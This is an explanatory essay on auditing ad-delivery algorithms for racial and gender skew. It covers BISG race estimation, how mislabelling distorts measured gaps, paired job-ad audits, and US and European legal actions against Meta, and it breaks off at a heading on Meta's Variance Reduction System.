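Many states' voter files don't record race, but an auditor can estimate it with *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG), which combines a Census Bureau table of surnames with census counts for the place where a person lives. Lenders and their regulators rely on BISG because US law bars credit card and car loan companies from requiring applicants to state their race. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) describes a case in which the federal consumer finance regulator used BISG, and which ended in a $98 million fine against a car loan company.

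### From a surname to a probability

The Census Bureau's table covers surnames that appear at least 100 times in census returns and gives the racial make-up of people with each one. Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches*, count 162,253 surnames in the 2010 table, covering more than 90 percent of the population. Some surnames are strong evidence of race. About 92 percent of people called Washington are Black, and 94 percent of people called Rodriguez are Hispanic. Other surnames are weak evidence on their own. For example, people called Lee are 44 percent Asian, 37 percent white and 17 percent Black.

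Knowing where someone lives helps most with names like Lee. In Florida, most voters called Lee are white or Black, according to Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*. To combine the two clues, BISG starts from Bayes' rule, where the vertical bar means "given":

**P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race, surname) / P(place | surname)**

The denominator is the same for every race, so it only scales the results to add up to 100 percent. The difficult term is P(place | race, surname), because the Census Bureau does not publish where, say, the Black people called Lee live. BISG replaces it with P(place | race), the share of all members of a racial group who live in the place:

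**P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)**

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The replacement is valid if surname and place are independent given race. For example, if you already know that someone is Black, their surname doesn't help you predict where they live.

Take an invented voter whose surname is 45 percent Black, 50 percent white and 5 percent other. A Black American is four times as likely as a white American to live in this voter's neighbourhood, and someone from another group is twice as likely:

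| | Black | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people with the surname | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| Place weight | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Share × weight | 1.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Divided by the total, 2.40 | 75% | 21% | 4% |

The surname alone made this voter slightly more likely to be white than Black, and the address reversed that.

The independence assumption is weakest where a racial category combines groups with different names and settlement histories. McCartan and colleagues give the example of Asian Americans named Gupta, who are more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States. For surnames too rare to be in the table, BISG relies on location alone. The census errors described earlier also affect its estimates.

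### From a probability to a list

An auditor cannot split a voter between lists according to the probability of each race, so the usual solution is to set a threshold. Anyone whose probability of being Black exceeds, say, 0.5 goes on the list of Black voters. Some of them will not be Black, and their share of the list is its *false discovery rate*.

To measure this rate, Imana and colleagues applied BISG to 100,000 North Carolina voters whose race the voter file records. At a threshold of 0.5, an audience that the auditor believed to be 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters would really consist of:

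| | Black | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| List labelled Black | 7,466 | 7,090 | 444 |
| List labelled white | 2,156 | 12,369 | 476 |

About 47 percent of the people labelled Black are white, and another 3 percent belong to other groups. The list labelled white is more accurate, but about 18 percent of the people on it are not white. Among the Black and white people in the whole audience, 33 percent are Black instead of 50 percent.

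These errors are larger than BISG's probabilities imply. Everyone on the list labelled Black had an estimated probability above 50 percent of being Black, so if the estimates had been right, fewer than half would have been mislabelled. When Imana and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.7, white people made up 38 percent of the list, although the estimates implied less than 30 percent. McCartan and colleagues found BISG's probabilities generally accurate for North Carolina voters, so the discrepancy may come from how each team applied the method. Either way, an auditor should measure the error rates on people whose race is known rather than calculate them from the probabilities.

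### How mislabelling shrinks the gap between two ads

Imana and colleagues say they initially expected that an audit could go wrong in either direction if half the people on a list were mislabelled. They then used a simple model of delivery to work out what would happen to a pair of ads, one that the software skews and one that it treats neutrally.

The neutral ad reaches every person on the lists with the same probability, *R*. The skewed ad reaches Black people with probability *R* × *S* and everyone else with probability *R* × (2 − *S*), where *S* is the skew parameter. An *S* of 1 means no skew, and a value below 1 means the ad reaches Black people less often.

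In the worked example, the audience is 30,000 people, *R* is 6.5 percent and *S* is 0.87. The skewed ad therefore reaches 5.655 percent of Black people and 7.345 percent of everyone else. On the list labelled Black, it reaches 422 Black people, 521 white people and 33 others, but the auditor counts all 976 as Black.

| Lists built from | Skewed ad (Black / white) | Neutral ad (Black / white) | Gap in Black share | Z |
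|---|---|---|---|---|
| True race | 848 / 1,102 | 975 / 975 | 6.5 points | 4.07 |
| BISG labels | 976 / 1,065 | 975 / 975 | 2.2 points | 1.39 |

The z-test would easily detect the skew if the auditor knew people's true race, but with BISG labels the z-statistic falls short of the 1.64 needed for significance, so the auditor would report finding no significant skew.

Imana and colleagues prove two theorems about this model. The first is that labelling error creates no skew where there is none. If *S* is 1, everyone has the same chance of seeing either ad, so it doesn't matter who is on which list. The second is that when the software does skew an ad, the auditor measures a smaller gap than the true one, because both lists contain Black and white people and the difference in treatment partly averages out.

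Their model also implies a useful approximation for how much of the skew survives:

**Fraction of the true skew measured ≈ Black share of the list labelled Black − Black share of the list labelled white**

In North Carolina this difference is 49.8 − 14.4, or about 35 percent. (The exact figure in the example is 34 percent, because the mislabelled lists also change how many people the skewed ad reaches.) With perfect labels it would be 100 percent. The number of viewers a test needs rises with the inverse square of the difference, so an auditor using these labels would need nearly nine times as many viewers to detect the same skew. A null result from BISG lists is therefore weak evidence that a platform is neutral.

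### Correcting the estimate

If the auditor knows the error rates, the shrinkage can be reversed. Let *b* be the rate at which the skewed ad reaches Black people and *w* the rate for everyone else. The platform's counts then give two equations with two unknowns:

- **List labelled Black:** 0.498*b* + 0.502*w* = 976 / 15,000
- **List labelled white:** 0.144*b* + 0.856*w* = 1,065 / 15,000

The solution is close to the true rates of 5.655 and 7.345 percent. Imana and colleagues solve for *R* and *S* instead, which is equivalent. They then apply the rates to the people actually on the lists and estimate that the skewed ad reached 544 Black and 1,429 white people, making its audience 27.6 percent Black. The neutral ad's audience was 33.1 percent Black.

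The corrected gap is 5.5 points rather than 6.5 because the audience turned out to be one third Black instead of half. The odds ratio is 0.77 in both cases because it doesn't depend on the make-up of the list.

When Imana and colleagues put the corrected counts into the z-test, Z rises from 1.39 to 3.73, and they conclude that their method can detect skew that an uncorrected test misses. The correction does give a better estimate of the skew's size, but a Z of 3.73 greatly overstates the evidence for it. Their first theorem shows that mislabelling makes no difference when there is no skew, so chance alone would then produce counts at least as uneven as 976 and 1,065 about 8 percent of the time. A Z of 3.73 implies a probability of 1 in 10,000 instead, but the correction only solves two equations and adds no information about the ads to support that lower figure.

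The error arises because the correction enlarges random differences between the lists along with real ones, and the auditor then runs the z-test on the corrected counts as if they were observed counts. With North Carolina's error rates, an auditor who declared significance whenever the corrected Z exceeded 1.64 would raise a false alarm about 25 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. The worked example doesn't show this because it uses expected counts, which have no random variation. A more defensible report would keep the uncorrected Z of 1.39 and give the corrected gap as 5.5 points, plus or minus about 8.

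Imana and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the correction only on simulated ads and treated the error rates as known exactly. Uncertainty in those rates matters most where auditors would want to use BISG, in states whose voter files omit race. The paper advises measuring the rates afresh for each location, but auditors have no ready way to do so in these states, and rates borrowed from elsewhere can mislead. Suppose an auditor used North Carolina's rate of 50 percent in a state where only 40 percent of people labelled Black were mislabelled. A true skew of 6.5 points would then come out as about 8.6.

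Matching names to accounts adds further error. In the earlier test of Meta's housing corrective, Meta matched white voters about 1.3 times as often as Black voters. If the same happened here, the matched accounts from the list labelled Black would be about 44 percent Black instead of 50 percent. The auditor can measure error rates on the uploaded names but can't see which of those names Meta matched.

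### What a higher threshold costs

A more reliable way to detect small skews is to make fewer labelling errors in the first place. Imana and colleagues simulated thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and recorded which skews an auditor would miss with BISG labels but detect with true race. Converted into percentage points, their results are:

| Audience size | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.9 |
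|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.5 to 13.5 | 4.5 to 9.5 | 4.5 to 6.5 |
| 30,000 | 2.5 to 7.5 | 2.5 to 5 | 2.5 to 4 |
| 60,000 | 1.5 to 5 | 1.5 to 4 | 1.5 to 2.5 |

With an audience of 30,000, for example, an auditor using a threshold of 0.5 would miss skews between 2.5 and 7.5 points. At a threshold of 0.9, that range shrinks to between 2.5 and 4 points.

The auditor has to discard everyone whose race is uncertain. When Chen and colleagues estimated the race of mortgage applicants from location alone, raising the probability required to assign a race from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the unclassified share from 6.5 to 63 percent. To fill a list of 15,000 voters, the auditor would need a much larger voter file and would have fewer people left for repeat tests on new audiences.

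The discarded people also differ systematically from those kept. Kozlowski and colleagues used names to estimate the race of 1.6 million US-affiliated scientific authors and found that thresholds undercounted Black authors and overcounted white ones. Many Black Americans have surnames that are also common among white Americans, so their names seldom pass a high threshold. With BISG, a Black voter called Lee is most likely to pass if they live in a heavily Black neighbourhood. An auditor can correct the numbers by drawing lists of equal size, but those lists will still over-represent Black voters who have distinctive surnames or live in segregated neighbourhoods. If the platform treats these voters differently from other Black voters, the audit will measure a skew that doesn't apply to Black users in general.

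### When labelling error exaggerates a gap

The theorem that mislabelling shrinks a skew depends on the assumption that the software responds to a person's true race and to nothing else that differs between the lists. Imana and colleagues defend this assumption partly because Meta's delivery software uses detailed records of behaviour, which probably track true race more closely than BISG does. But BISG labels also reflect where people live, and an ad platform may respond to that as well.

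Chen and colleagues use an invented lender to show how inferring race from address can exaggerate a disparity. Two neighbourhoods each have 100 loan applicants. In the richer one, 70 applicants belong to an advantaged racial group and 30 to a disadvantaged group, and in the poorer one the numbers are reversed. The lender approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and no one in the poorer one, so it approves 70 percent of advantaged applicants and 30 percent of disadvantaged applicants, a gap of 40 points. An analyst who knows only addresses, and assigns each applicant to the group with a probability above 0.5, would label everyone in the richer neighbourhood as advantaged and everyone in the poorer one as disadvantaged, and would measure a gap of 100 points.

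The same thing can happen with ads. Suppose one neighbourhood is 70 percent Black, another is 30 percent Black, and everyone else in both is white. The software ignores race but shows an ad to 6 percent of people in the mostly Black neighbourhood and 7 percent in the mostly white one. A neutral ad reaches 6.5 percent of people in both. An auditor who knew each person's race would find that the first ad reached 6.3 percent of Black people and 6.7 percent of white people, a skew of 1.5 points. Labelling everyone by their neighbourhood's majority race would give a skew of 3.8 points, more than twice as large.

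Two effects therefore push the measured gap in opposite directions. If the software treats Black and white neighbours differently, mislabelling mixes the two groups and shrinks the gap. Chasalow and colleagues prove this for a single place, assuming surnames have no effect of their own, and in their formula the gap shrinks by the same factor as in the approximation above. But if delivery differs between neighbourhoods, a threshold exaggerates the gap because it sorts people by neighbourhood more sharply than by race.

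To see which effect is larger in practice, Chen and colleagues used about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which recorded each applicant's race. They estimated race from the census tract alone because the public data contain no surnames. The thresholded estimates exaggerated the gaps in approval between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, largely because Black and Hispanic applicants in neighbourhoods dominated by their own group had lower approval rates than those elsewhere. A threshold of 0.5 produced a smaller error than 0.9, but Chen and colleagues warn against taking this as a reason to use low thresholds, because the two effects happened to offset each other more closely at 0.5 and might not do so in other data.

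In *Imperfect Inferences*, Rieke, Hsu and colleagues (2022) compared inferred race with the race that Uber users had reported and agreed to share for research. According to Imana and colleagues' summary, the inference methods substantially underestimated some racial disparities and overestimated others, but could still be useful for finding their direction. An auditor should therefore not describe a skew measured with BISG lists as a minimum without some reason to think that the software was responding to race itself and not to neighbourhood.

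Including surnames should reduce the risk of exaggeration, because neighbours with different surnames can then receive different labels. An auditor can also limit the risk by drawing both lists from similar neighbourhoods, though this leaves fewer voters to choose from.

### Better estimators that need individual records

Statisticians can estimate racial gaps without assigning each person to a single racial group. The simplest method, *weighting*, counts the voter in the worked example as 0.75 of a Black person and 0.21 of a white person. In Chen and colleagues' invented case, where approval depends only on the neighbourhood, weighting gives the correct gap of 40 points. It gives the wrong gap when people of different races with the same surname and address have different outcomes. In the mortgage data, weighting understated the gaps, which thresholds had overstated.

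Weighting can also exaggerate a gap. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, the lender still approves more people in the richer neighbourhood but slightly favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood. The true gap is 10 points, but using a threshold gives an estimate of 46 points and weighting gives about 18.

McCartan and colleagues developed *BIRDiE* (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation) to avoid the main weakness of weighting. Weighting assumes that race makes no difference to the outcome once surname and place are known, which is hard to justify when investigating a racial gap. BIRDiE instead assumes that surname makes no difference once race and place are known. If people with a mostly Black surname register as Democrats more often than people in the same neighbourhood with a mostly white surname, this assumption implies that the difference comes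 from race and not from the name. By comparing thousands of surnames, the method can estimate a separate rate for each racial group.

McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on North Carolina voters, among whom the gap in Democratic registration was 54.6 points. Weighting had captured less than half of that gap, while BIRDiE estimated it at 48.5 points. The assumption would fail if names affected the outcome directly, as when an employer rejects applicants because of their surnames. It could also fail within broad racial categories that combine several ethnic groups.

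Another approach uses the outcome as a clue to race. If most Democrats in a neighbourhood are Black, learning that a resident is a Democrat raises the probability that the resident is Black. Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues (2024), in *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved*, propose two versions. One adjusts the census figures for each place using a sample of people whose race and outcome are both known, then adds the surname in the usual way. The other trains a machine-learning model on BISG's probabilities, the outcome and other information. Both improved estimates of racial gaps in home-loan and voter data, but they need a sample with recorded race from the setting under study.

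An ad auditor can't use any of these methods in their ordinary form, because they all require each person's outcome, which here is whether a particular voter saw the ad. Meta reports that the ad reached 976 people in the markets assigned to the list labelled Black, but not which 976. Some may have had a 51 percent probability of being Black and others 99 percent, but the auditor can't tell which, and so can't weight each person's outcome by that probability. BIRDiE would require data on how often people with each surname saw the ad, and Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues' methods would require a sample of people whose race and exposure to the ad were both known.

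The auditor could recover a little of this detail by sorting voters into several probability bands and assigning each band to a different media market, so that the report gives a count for each band. But a state has only a few markets, each band would contain fewer people, and differences between markets would be harder to separate from differences between bands. The two-list correction is a crude version of the same idea, and the auditor can use it because it needs only totals and error rates.

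Methods that improve the race estimates themselves are easier to use because the auditor applies them before uploading anything. The newest is *list-powered BISG*, or ℓBISG, which Chasalow and colleagues describe in a paper dated November 20, 2026. It replaces the census surname table with a list of typical names for each group, which experts or a large language model can supply. Software represents each name as a set of numbers, with similar names getting similar numbers, and uses the lists to sort names into clusters.

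The lists alone would give poor probabilities. "Lee" appears on the list of Asian names, for example, but Asian people are a small group in Florida. ℓBISG therefore compares where names in each cluster are common with where each racial group lives. If a cluster is common in the same places as Black residents, the method infers that many people with those names are Black. For each cluster, every place supplies an equation of this form:

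**Cluster's share of names in a place = sum over groups of (cluster's share of names within the group × group's share of the place)**

If there are at least as many places as racial groups, and the places differ enough in racial make-up, the equations determine how common the cluster is within each group. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that each person belongs to each group.

Chasalow and colleagues tested ℓBISG on voter files from Florida and North Carolina, the 1900 US census and Lebanon's voter registry, which records religious sect. It was about as accurate as ordinary BISG where both were available. An auditor could therefore try to build lists for ethnic groups that the Census Bureau's surname table does not separate, or in countries that have no such table, provided a suitable list of names and addresses exists and the platform accepts it.

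An auditor who builds a list this way must still assign each person to a group. In Florida, Chasalow and colleagues assigned every voter to the group with the highest probability under ordinary BISG, which overstated the white share of the electorate by 5.8 points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities instead reduced those errors to 1.4 and 0.8 points. An auditor can use the averages to estimate the make-up of a list before uploading it, but the platform reports only totals after the ads run.

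## From measured skew to a claim of discrimination

Suppose a pair of ads has produced a gap that neither chance nor labelling errors can explain. The auditor can now say that the platform showed the warehouse ad to relatively fewer Black users than the driver ad. Whether the platform discriminated is a further question, because that accusation combines five claims, and each needs its own evidence:

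| Claim | Evidence needed | Does a paired audit supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The audiences differed | Counts of viewers by group, and a test for chance | Yes |
| The platform caused the difference | A second ad with the same budget, timing and target audience | Yes |
| Race, or a stand-in for race, drove the difference | Knowledge of which user data the models relied on | In part |
| No legitimate reason explains the difference | A comparison that holds such reasons constant | Only if the auditor chose the pair for that purpose |
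| The difference harmed people | Data on what people missed and what they did instead | No |

A paired audit varies the ads but not the users, so it gives only indirect evidence that race caused the skew. Kaplan and colleagues came closest to direct evidence when they changed the apparent race of a face pictured in an ad and found that the racial make-up of the audience changed with it. That result makes it hard to believe that race played no part in delivery. But the software could have relied on a racial label, the pages people had liked or where they lived, and an outsider would see the same counts in each case.

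Harm is even harder to see from outside. If two ads each reach 1,500 people, an 8-point gap means one reached 120 fewer Black users than the other. If one viewer in 100 clicks and one clicker in ten applies, those 120 users would have submitted less than one application. In a campaign that reached 1.5 million people, the same gap would mean about 120 fewer applications from Black users. Auditors' own ads reach too few people to show such losses, and auditors can't see who saw other advertisers' ads or whether the people who missed an ad heard about the job elsewhere.

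Auditors can do more to control for legitimate reasons for a skew if they choose the right pair of ads. For job ads, the obvious legitimate reason is that more people in one group are qualified for the work.

### Jobs with the same requirements

Ali and colleagues had compared occupations as different as lumber work and cleaning, so Facebook could reply that its software had simply found people suited to each job. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, tested that explanation by pairing jobs that had similar requirements but were at employers with different gender balances:

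| Job | Employer with fewer women | Employer with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2% of drivers) | Instacart (more than 50% of drivers) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff, perhaps 14% of technical staff) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (17.9% of sales staff at car dealers generally) | Reeds Jewelers (62% of sales staff at jewellers generally) |

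Someone who can deliver pizza can usually deliver groceries. If fewer women than men in the target audience were able to do driving work, and the software took this into account, women would make up a smaller share of the people who saw each ad. That would not explain why the Instacart ad reached relatively more women than the Domino's ad. Software that had learned from the kinds of people already connected with each company could produce that difference.

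The researchers ran the ads on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021. They used neutral wording, pictured a company logo or office, and linked each ad to a real vacancy. Each ad had a budget of $50 and ran for up to a day, with the goal of finding people likely to respond. They repeated every pair of ads on three audiences.

Facebook reports viewers' gender, but LinkedIn reports only their county, so for LinkedIn the researchers used the regional design described earlier. They replaced race with gender and media markets with North Carolina's counties, and flipped some of the audiences. Each voter list had 790,000 to 955,000 names, and LinkedIn found accounts for about 12 percent of them.

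On Facebook, all nine runs showed a statistically significant skew that matched the employers' existing gender balance. For example, the Domino's ad reached relatively more men than the Instacart ad, and the Netflix ad reached relatively more women than the Nvidia ad. The researchers counted impressions instead of people, which inflates Z-scores, but this is unlikely to matter for the sales jobs, where the Z-scores on Facebook were 11 or more. If every viewer had seen the ad twice, a Z-score of 11 would fall to about 7.8, well above the 1.96 threshold for significance.

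On LinkedIn, eight of the nine runs showed no significant skew. The exception, one of the runs for sales jobs, had a Z-score just above the threshold. With nine tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false positive is 37 percent. The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of this skew. It says the skew was the opposite of what the researchers expected, but also says that more women saw the Reeds ad, which is what they expected.

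The LinkedIn result is good evidence against a large skew but weak evidence against a small one. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* includes LinkedIn's counts for one run of each pair, which allow a rough check. Women made up 54.5 percent of identified viewers for the Instacart ad and 49.2 percent for the Domino's ad, a gap of 5 points in the expected direction. The gap was less than 1 point for the engineering jobs and 6 points in the opposite direction for the sales jobs. None of the gaps was significant, but with about 450 identified viewers per ad, a gap would have to be about 9 points wide for the test to detect it four times out of five.

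The samples were this small partly because LinkedIn hides viewers' locations in any county where an ad had only one or two viewers. Between 31 and 44 percent of impressions in these runs had no county listed, so the researchers could not assign them a gender.

Facebook could still have blamed the advertiser for asking it to find people likely to respond. Imana and colleagues therefore repeated the Facebook ads with the goal of *reach*, which asks the platform to show an ad to as many people as possible. The gaps shrank, but seven of the nine runs still showed significant skew. The advertiser's choice of goal may have increased the skew, but it can't have been the only cause.

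### What equal qualifications leave open

These results make it hard to attribute Facebook's skew to differences in qualification, but other explanations remain. Women might prefer shopping for groceries to delivering pizza at night, or they might know Instacart better because they are customers. The researchers measured who saw the ads but not who would have wanted the jobs, so they can't rule out that Facebook correctly predicted a difference in interest. They also can't tell whether its software used gender itself or something correlated with it.

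Whether two jobs have similar requirements is also a matter of judgment. Two software jobs may call for different programming languages or years of experience, and the researchers had to find real vacancies that were open at the same time. Domino's 98 percent male figure came from a British pay report, although the job was in North Carolina. If the American figure is different, the researchers had less reason to predict the direction of the skew, but the gap they measured is unaffected.

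The paper's wording is sometimes stronger than its evidence. In describing the method, the researchers say they would conclude Facebook's algorithm was discriminatory if it showed the Instacart ad to relatively more women. After presenting the results, they say more cautiously that the algorithms "may be responsible for unlawful discriminatory outcomes". The cautious version is easier to defend, because the experiment can't settle the legal and moral question of whether predicted interest is an acceptable reason for showing a job ad to fewer women.

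The study also predates the corrective for job ads that Meta introduced in 2023, and it covered only gender. To use the same design for race, an auditor would need employers that offer similar jobs but whose staffs are known to differ in racial makeup. The later college-ad audit applied the same idea to colleges and their students.

### The case for showing ads by relevance

Meta could accept all of these measurements and still argue that it was serving its users and advertisers well. Most people ignore most ads, so showing each ad to those most likely to want it saves them time and the advertiser money. If groups respond at different rates, showing ads to them equally would lose some of those savings.

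Suppose an employer can afford 1,000 impressions, which cost the same for everyone. Women click on the ad 3 percent of the time and men 1 percent:

| Delivery | Impressions (women / men) | Clicks (women / men) | Total clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| By predicted relevance | 800 / 200 | 24 / 2 | 26 |
| Equal exposure | 500 / 500 | 15 / 5 | 20 |

With equal exposure, nine fewer women and three more men click on a job that interests them, so the employer gets six fewer clicks, a drop of 23 percent. If ads shown to women cost more, as Lambrecht and Tucker found, an employer that requires equal exposure may also have to pay more for each impression or reach fewer people.

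This concern also arises outside advertising. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) reports cases in which rules meant to make automated decisions fairer left some subgroups much worse off. Anyone proposing a rule that requires equal exposure should therefore have to show that it helps the people it is meant to help.

Critics of relevance-based delivery have several replies, including that a group's average response is a poor guide to how any particular person would respond. A man who would click on the ad misses it because other men would not. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann, makes a related point in *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an October 2026 interview with the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı. In Bannor's view, fitting a profile doesn't show that a person is suited to a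 job or qualified for it.

This reply works best against crude predictions, because a model that knew each person's interests would show the ad to that man.

A deeper problem is that response rates depend partly on what the platform has shown people before. If it has rarely shown women ads for engineering jobs, it has little evidence of how many would respond, and some women may never have learned that such jobs were open to them. Lambrecht and Tucker's science-careers ad is also a reason not to assume that platforms show ads to the people most interested in them.

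Clicks are also a poor measure of what a job ad is worth. An employer wants good hires, so ten extra clicks from curious people may be worth less than one from a strong applicant the employer would not otherwise have found. An applicant who misses a job ad can lose years of higher pay, while seeing an irrelevant ad takes only a second of attention. The defence is therefore much stronger for country music ads than for job ads.

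The strongest reply to Meta's defence is that some of the skew may be avoidable. If the platform could find nearly as many good applicants with a less skewed audience, its interest in relevance would not justify all of the skew. An outsider can't easily test this, because that would require running the platform's auctions with a different model.

### Disparate impact and the Justice Department's complaint

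US law handles this dispute partly through the doctrine of *disparate impact*, under which a practice can be discriminatory because of its unequal effects, even if nobody intended them. This is useful to auditors, who can measure effects but can't see intentions. For housing, a regulation of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) turns the doctrine into a three-step test:

1. The person bringing the claim shows that a specific practice has caused, or will predictably cause, a discriminatory effect.
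2. The defendant shows that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate interest.
3. The person bringing the claim can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve that interest.

A paired audit can help with the first step. Relevance matters at the second step, and an alternative way of delivering ads matters at the third. A claimant using this test doesn't have to prove that the platform's models used race.

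The Justice Department alleged more than unequal effects when it sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act on June 21, 2022. It alleged that the algorithms that chose who saw housing ads relied in part on characteristics protected by that law, which include race, sex, religion and disability. The case followed an investigation by HUD, which, unlike an outside auditor, could demand information from the company.

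A federal court approved a settlement six days after the complaint, so no judge ruled on the allegations. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act at the time, and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System. The system mattered more than the penalty, which was trivial for a company of Meta's size.

### The suit over college ads in Washington

The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation, sued Meta in Washington, D.C., on February 11, 2025, alleging racial discrimination in access to higher education. *ERC v. Meta Complaint* (2025) accuses Meta of disproportionately steering ads for for-profit colleges to Black users and ads for public colleges to white users. Imana and colleagues had measured the same pattern in their 2024 audit.

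The Equal Rights Center's suit relies on two District laws. The Human Rights Act forbids businesses from denying people equal enjoyment of their services because of race, and the consumer protection law forbids unfair or misleading trade practices. The center argues that Meta broke both by steering ads partly by race while telling users it chose ads for their relevance and value.

Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia denied Meta's motion to dismiss the case on July 24, 2025. Her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* addresses several of the gaps between a measured skew and a legal claim. On disparate impact, she held that the Equal Rights Center had to identify a specific practice and connect it to a disparity, and that it had done so by alleging that Meta's delivery algorithm made Black users more likely to see certain ads.

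Meta also relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that protects online services from liability for content supplied by others. Meta argued that the law protected it because the colleges had written the ads. Williams rejected this because the alleged harm came from how Meta steered the ads, not from what the colleges had written. A paired audit is well suited to showing such steering.

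Meta also objected that the complaint contained no facts about how many Black users in Washington had received the ads, or whether any had attended a for-profit college and done worse as a result. The judge treated this as a question about the merits, which she did not have to decide yet. It could become a serious problem later because the 2024 audit used voters in North Carolina and Florida. The Equal Rights Center would need evidence that Meta's software behaved similarly toward users in Washington, and other evidence of how seeing the ads harmed them.

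At this stage the court had to accept the factual allegations as true, so its refusal to dismiss the case is not a finding that Meta discriminated, and the claims have yet to be proved. Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, writes that the court "held this was 'archetypal' discrimination", but Williams used the word to describe the allegation. She ordered Meta to answer the complaint by August 14, 2025, and both sides to propose a schedule for the case by September 2.

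### The Dutch and French decisions on job ads

European equality bodies have found against Meta in two cases, both based on tests by Global Witness, a campaign group based in Britain. The group took real vacancies from the job site Indeed, advertised them on Facebook with gender-neutral pictures and wording, and checked after about a week who had seen the ads. According to HRD's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm*, Global Witness reported in 2023 that its ads for mechanics in six countries, including the Netherlands and France, reached audiences that were 91 percent male. Its ads for preschool teachers went mainly to women.

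These tests did less than the 2021 audit to rule out legitimate reasons for the skew. Mechanics and preschool teachers need different training, so Facebook could have shown each ad to people who were qualified for the job. But the gaps were very large, and they appeared in several countries even though the advertiser had not asked for them.

Bureau Clara Wichmann took the results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which ruled on February 18, 2025. According to a CNN report carried by KVIA, the Institute found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate by gender. The burden of proof was decisive because, once the tests had raised a reasonable suspicion of discrimination, Meta had to explain the pattern, and the complainants did not have to show how the software had produced it.

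According to *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025), the Institute also found that Meta should have monitored its algorithm and adjusted it to stop it from reinforcing gender stereotypes. On this view, a company is responsible for a skew that its software learned, even if nobody programmed it in.

Bannor, a lawyer for the complainants who gives only their side's account, says Meta acknowledged at the hearing that its algorithm used age, gender, location and interests to decide who saw which ads. That is direct evidence about the algorithm's inputs, which no paired audit could have supplied. She also says the Institute found no age discrimination, even though the tests had measured a skew by age, with some ads shown more often to some age groups than to others.

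Meta argued throughout the case that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. The Institute can't enforce its decisions, which are formally opinions, but courts can take them into account.

France's equality body, the Défenseur des Droits, reached a similar conclusion on October 10, 2025. Global Witness and two women's groups, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, had brought the complaint, according to Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*. The Défenseur found that Facebook's system for distributing job ads treated users differently because of their gender and called this indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact.

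The Défenseur gave Meta three months to fix the problem. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reported in early November that the company had rejected the decision. The Défenseur can publicise a company's refusal but can't fine the company. A year after the decision, Anadolu Ajansı's description of both European rulings mentioned no penalty or change to the delivery algorithm in response.

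### US enforcement since 2025

The federal government has turned against disparate-impact liability, the doctrine that makes audits of effects most useful. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority (Executive Order 14281). In December the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal money. The health department followed with its own final rule, according to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026).

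Those rules matter more to a university or hospital that buys ads than to Meta. For housing ads, the important change is HUD's January 2026 proposal to delete the regulation that contains the three-step test. Lehman (2026) explains in *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* that courts would then have to decide without agency rules when disparate impact claims can succeed. In August, HUD (2026) proposed removing disparate impact from its Title VI regulations too, and reopened comments for 60 days. Both changes are still proposals.

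HUD's reasons include a serious objection to disparate-impact doctrine itself. An organisation that can be liable for unequal outcomes has to measure them by race, and may then treat people differently by race to even out the results. HUD argues that this encourages the discrimination that the Constitution forbids. Its argument concerns recipients of federal money, but the same tension arises when an ad platform estimates users' race to correct an audience. Defenders of the doctrine can reply that a platform may also reduce a skew by removing a feature that causes it, without using anyone's race to decide which ads they see.

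HUD can't abolish disparate-impact claims over housing by changing its regulations, because the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that people can bring them under the Fair Housing Act, as the housing coalition NLIHC notes in its newsletter, *Memo to Members*. An auditor's evidence could still support a private suit over housing ads, but the claimant would have to pay for the case and obtain the company's records through the courts, without a federal investigation to build on.

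The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026) reports that 14 state attorneys general issued guidance on September 17 saying they would continue to enforce civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare. The college-ads case in Washington relies on local law, so the changes to federal regulations do not remove its legal basis.

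## Checking a platform's repair from outside

The 2022 settlement with the Justice Department required Meta to build the Variance Reduction System for housing ads. To test it, an auditor can again run paired ads, this time using two identical ads and having the correction applied to only one. The auditor also needs to know how many people each ad reached, because Meta could even out an ad's audience by showing the ad to fewer people.

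### How VRS adjusts an ad's audience

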